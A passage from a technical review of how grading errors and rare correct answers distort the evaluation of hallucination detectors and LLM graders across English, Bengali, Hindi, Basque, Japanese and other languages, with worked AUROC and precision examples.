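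These grading errors could explain much of the gap between English and Bengali on capitals. Llama's measured accuracy was 86% in English and 37% in Bengali. If every grading error in English was a wrong answer accepted, and every one in Bengali was a right answer rejected, its real accuracy would be about 76% in English and 55% in Bengali, and the gap would shrink from 49 points to 21. This is the extreme case, and samples of 50 are small, but it suggests spelling accounts for part of what looks like missing knowledge.

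### A perfect detector scored against wrong labels

Wrong labels also distort a detector's score. Suppose a detector ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC should be 1. The test has 500 right and 500 wrong answers, but the grader mislabels 10% of each group. The answers labelled right are now 450 right ones and 50 wrong ones, and those labelled wrong are the reverse. AUROC compares one answer from each labelled group:

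- In 81% of pairs, both labels are correct, and the detector gets credit for ranking the answers correctly.
- In 1% of pairs, both labels are wrong, so the detector's correct ranking counts as an error.
- In the other 18%, the answers are really both right or both wrong. Their order is a matter of chance, so half of these pairs count in the detector's favour.

The measured AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. More generally, let α be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and β the share of answers labelled wrong that really are right. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores within each group, then

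$$AUROC_{measured} = 0.5 + (\alpha - \beta)\,(AUROC_{true} - 0.5)$$

If the groups are the same size and labels are wrong at random at rate p, the factor α − β equals 1 − 2p, which is the form given in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025). A useless detector still scores 0.5, so wrong labels make good and bad detectors look more alike.

The damage from grading errors depends on how many answers are correct and which labels are wrong. Each row below describes a perfect detector tested on 1,000 answers, 100 of them mislabelled.

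| Right answers | Labelling errors | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 right and 50 wrong answers mislabelled | 0.90 |
| 300 | 30 right and 70 wrong answers mislabelled | 0.87 |
| 300 | 100 right answers labelled wrong | 0.94 |
| 50 | 5 right and 95 wrong answers mislabelled | 0.66 |

In the last row, only 45 of the 140 answers labelled correct are actually correct. The same grading errors that lower a perfect detector's score by a tenth in a balanced test make it look mediocre when the model rarely answers correctly.

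The effect of grading errors also depends on whether they fall on easy or hard cases. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the same average effect for balanced tests and finds that the worst-case effect is much larger. In the first row of the table, the measured AUROC would be 0.81 if the errors fell on the answers the detector was most confident about, and 0.99 if they fell on those it was least confident about. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared several kinds of label error, each at a rate of 15%. Random errors made detectors look worse than they were, because many fell on easy cases that the detectors had classified correctly.

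The formula gives a rough correction for Datta and colleagues' probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe's AUROC on capitals was 0.80 in English and 0.69 in Bengali. Under the extreme grading assumption above, the true scores would be about 0.84 and 0.77, so the drop would be 7 points instead of 11. The real effect could differ because the probe was trained on labels with the same flaws. It may have learned that certain names tend to be marked wrong, which would raise its measured score without making it better at finding errors.

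The GPT-4.1 graders that Kyriakou and colleagues used were least reliable in Japanese. Their agreement with native speakers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.65 in Japanese and between 0.75 and 0.83 in the other languages. This comparison used about 50 answers per language. On those answers, a perfect detector would score about 0.88 in Japanese and 0.92 in English if it were judged against the graders' labels. Faulty labels are unlikely to be the main reason the French-trained probe for Qwen3 8B did badly in Japanese, because a Japanese-trained probe did well with labels from the same graders.

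### Language models as graders

Many studies use a language model to supply the labels, as KoSimpleQA does with GPT-4o, so their results depend on how well such models detect errors in each language.

*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models classify errors in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. GPT-4o inserted one false element into each correct answer or dialogue summary, and native speakers checked the results. The tested models then received the original and altered versions together and had to classify the error as one of three types.

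| Model | Answers, English | Answers, Hindi | Summaries, English | Summaries, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 81.2% | 80.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 85.9% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% | 71.6% | 70.3% | 61.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.5% | 56.7% | 56.1% | 46.8% |

Every model scored lowest in Hindi, typically by 7 to 9 points. The models were told that the second version contained an error and were given the correct text, so the scores do not measure how often they would detect a false answer unaided. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in recognising errors it had written itself.

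*Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) sets a task closer to real grading, using statements from South African government websites in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced errors into half of the 3,500 statements in each language by changing a date, organisation, number or place. In one example, the six-month deadline for claiming unemployment insurance became two years. Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters detected up to 23.6% fewer of these errors in the other four languages than in English.

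The subject matter was local in every language, so this gap comes from the language. Giving the models relevant facts narrowed the gap by 59.4% on average, but Ralethe and Buys call this an upper bound because a real search system would not always find the right facts. Some of the gap may also come from faulty test items. Native speakers checked 2,000 statement pairs, and both annotators found a fault in 158 of them, or about 8%.

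Grading errors also depend on the instructions given to the grader. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) checked automatic labels against 900 human-annotated examples. When graders judged whether an answer was faithful to the reference instead of whether it was true, their errors were mostly true answers labelled as hallucinations. Asking about factual correctness reduced these errors for most graders.

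A grader that works well in English may work poorly in other languages. Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested an existing grader, built on Llama 2 7B and trained on English examples, and found that its kappa with human judgements was 0.71 in English but 0.20 in Basque. Their own Gemma 2 grader, trained on both English and translated examples, reached 0.74 in English and 0.60 in Basque. Ready-made hallucination detectors can vary as much between languages. In *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), which tests whether detectors can find errors in answers about scientific papers, the detector HHEM scored 0.49 out of 1 in English and 0.09 in Telugu.

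### When nearly all answers are wrong

Mistral 7B got 73% of mTREx's country questions right in English and 5% in Bengali. Datta and colleagues chose AUROC partly because a detector can't score well on it by labelling every answer wrong, as it could on plain accuracy. But AUROC doesn't show how much less useful the same detector is when right answers are rare. If a detector accepted 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in both languages, about 92% of the answers it accepted would be right in English, but only about 17% in Bengali.

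| Out of 1,000 answers | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 584 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54 | 190 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 92% | 17% |

The detector separates right from wrong answers equally well in both languages, but five out of six answers it accepts in Bengali would be wrong. For 80% of accepted Bengali answers to be right, it would have to accept only about 1% of the wrong ones. A balanced test such as Multi-Hall-SA cannot reveal this problem because half of its statements are true.

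Unlike AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how often the model answers correctly. It summarizes the share of accepted answers that are right as a detector accepts more of them. Kyriakou and colleagues' French-trained probe for Qwen3 8B had nearly the same AUROC on MKQA in Spanish and Russian, but its AUPR was 0.53 in Spanish and 0.43 in Russian. At least part of that difference arises because the model answered 18% of the Spanish questions correctly and 13% of the Russian ones.

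Random guessing can get a good ECE on such a test. A baseline that guessed "right" or "wrong" in proportion to Qwen3 8B's success rate had an average ECE of 0.04 on MKQA, lower than the probe's in every language.

Training a detector also takes more grading when right answers are rare. A team would have to grade about 4,000 of Mistral 7B's answers to Bengali country questions to collect 200 right ones.
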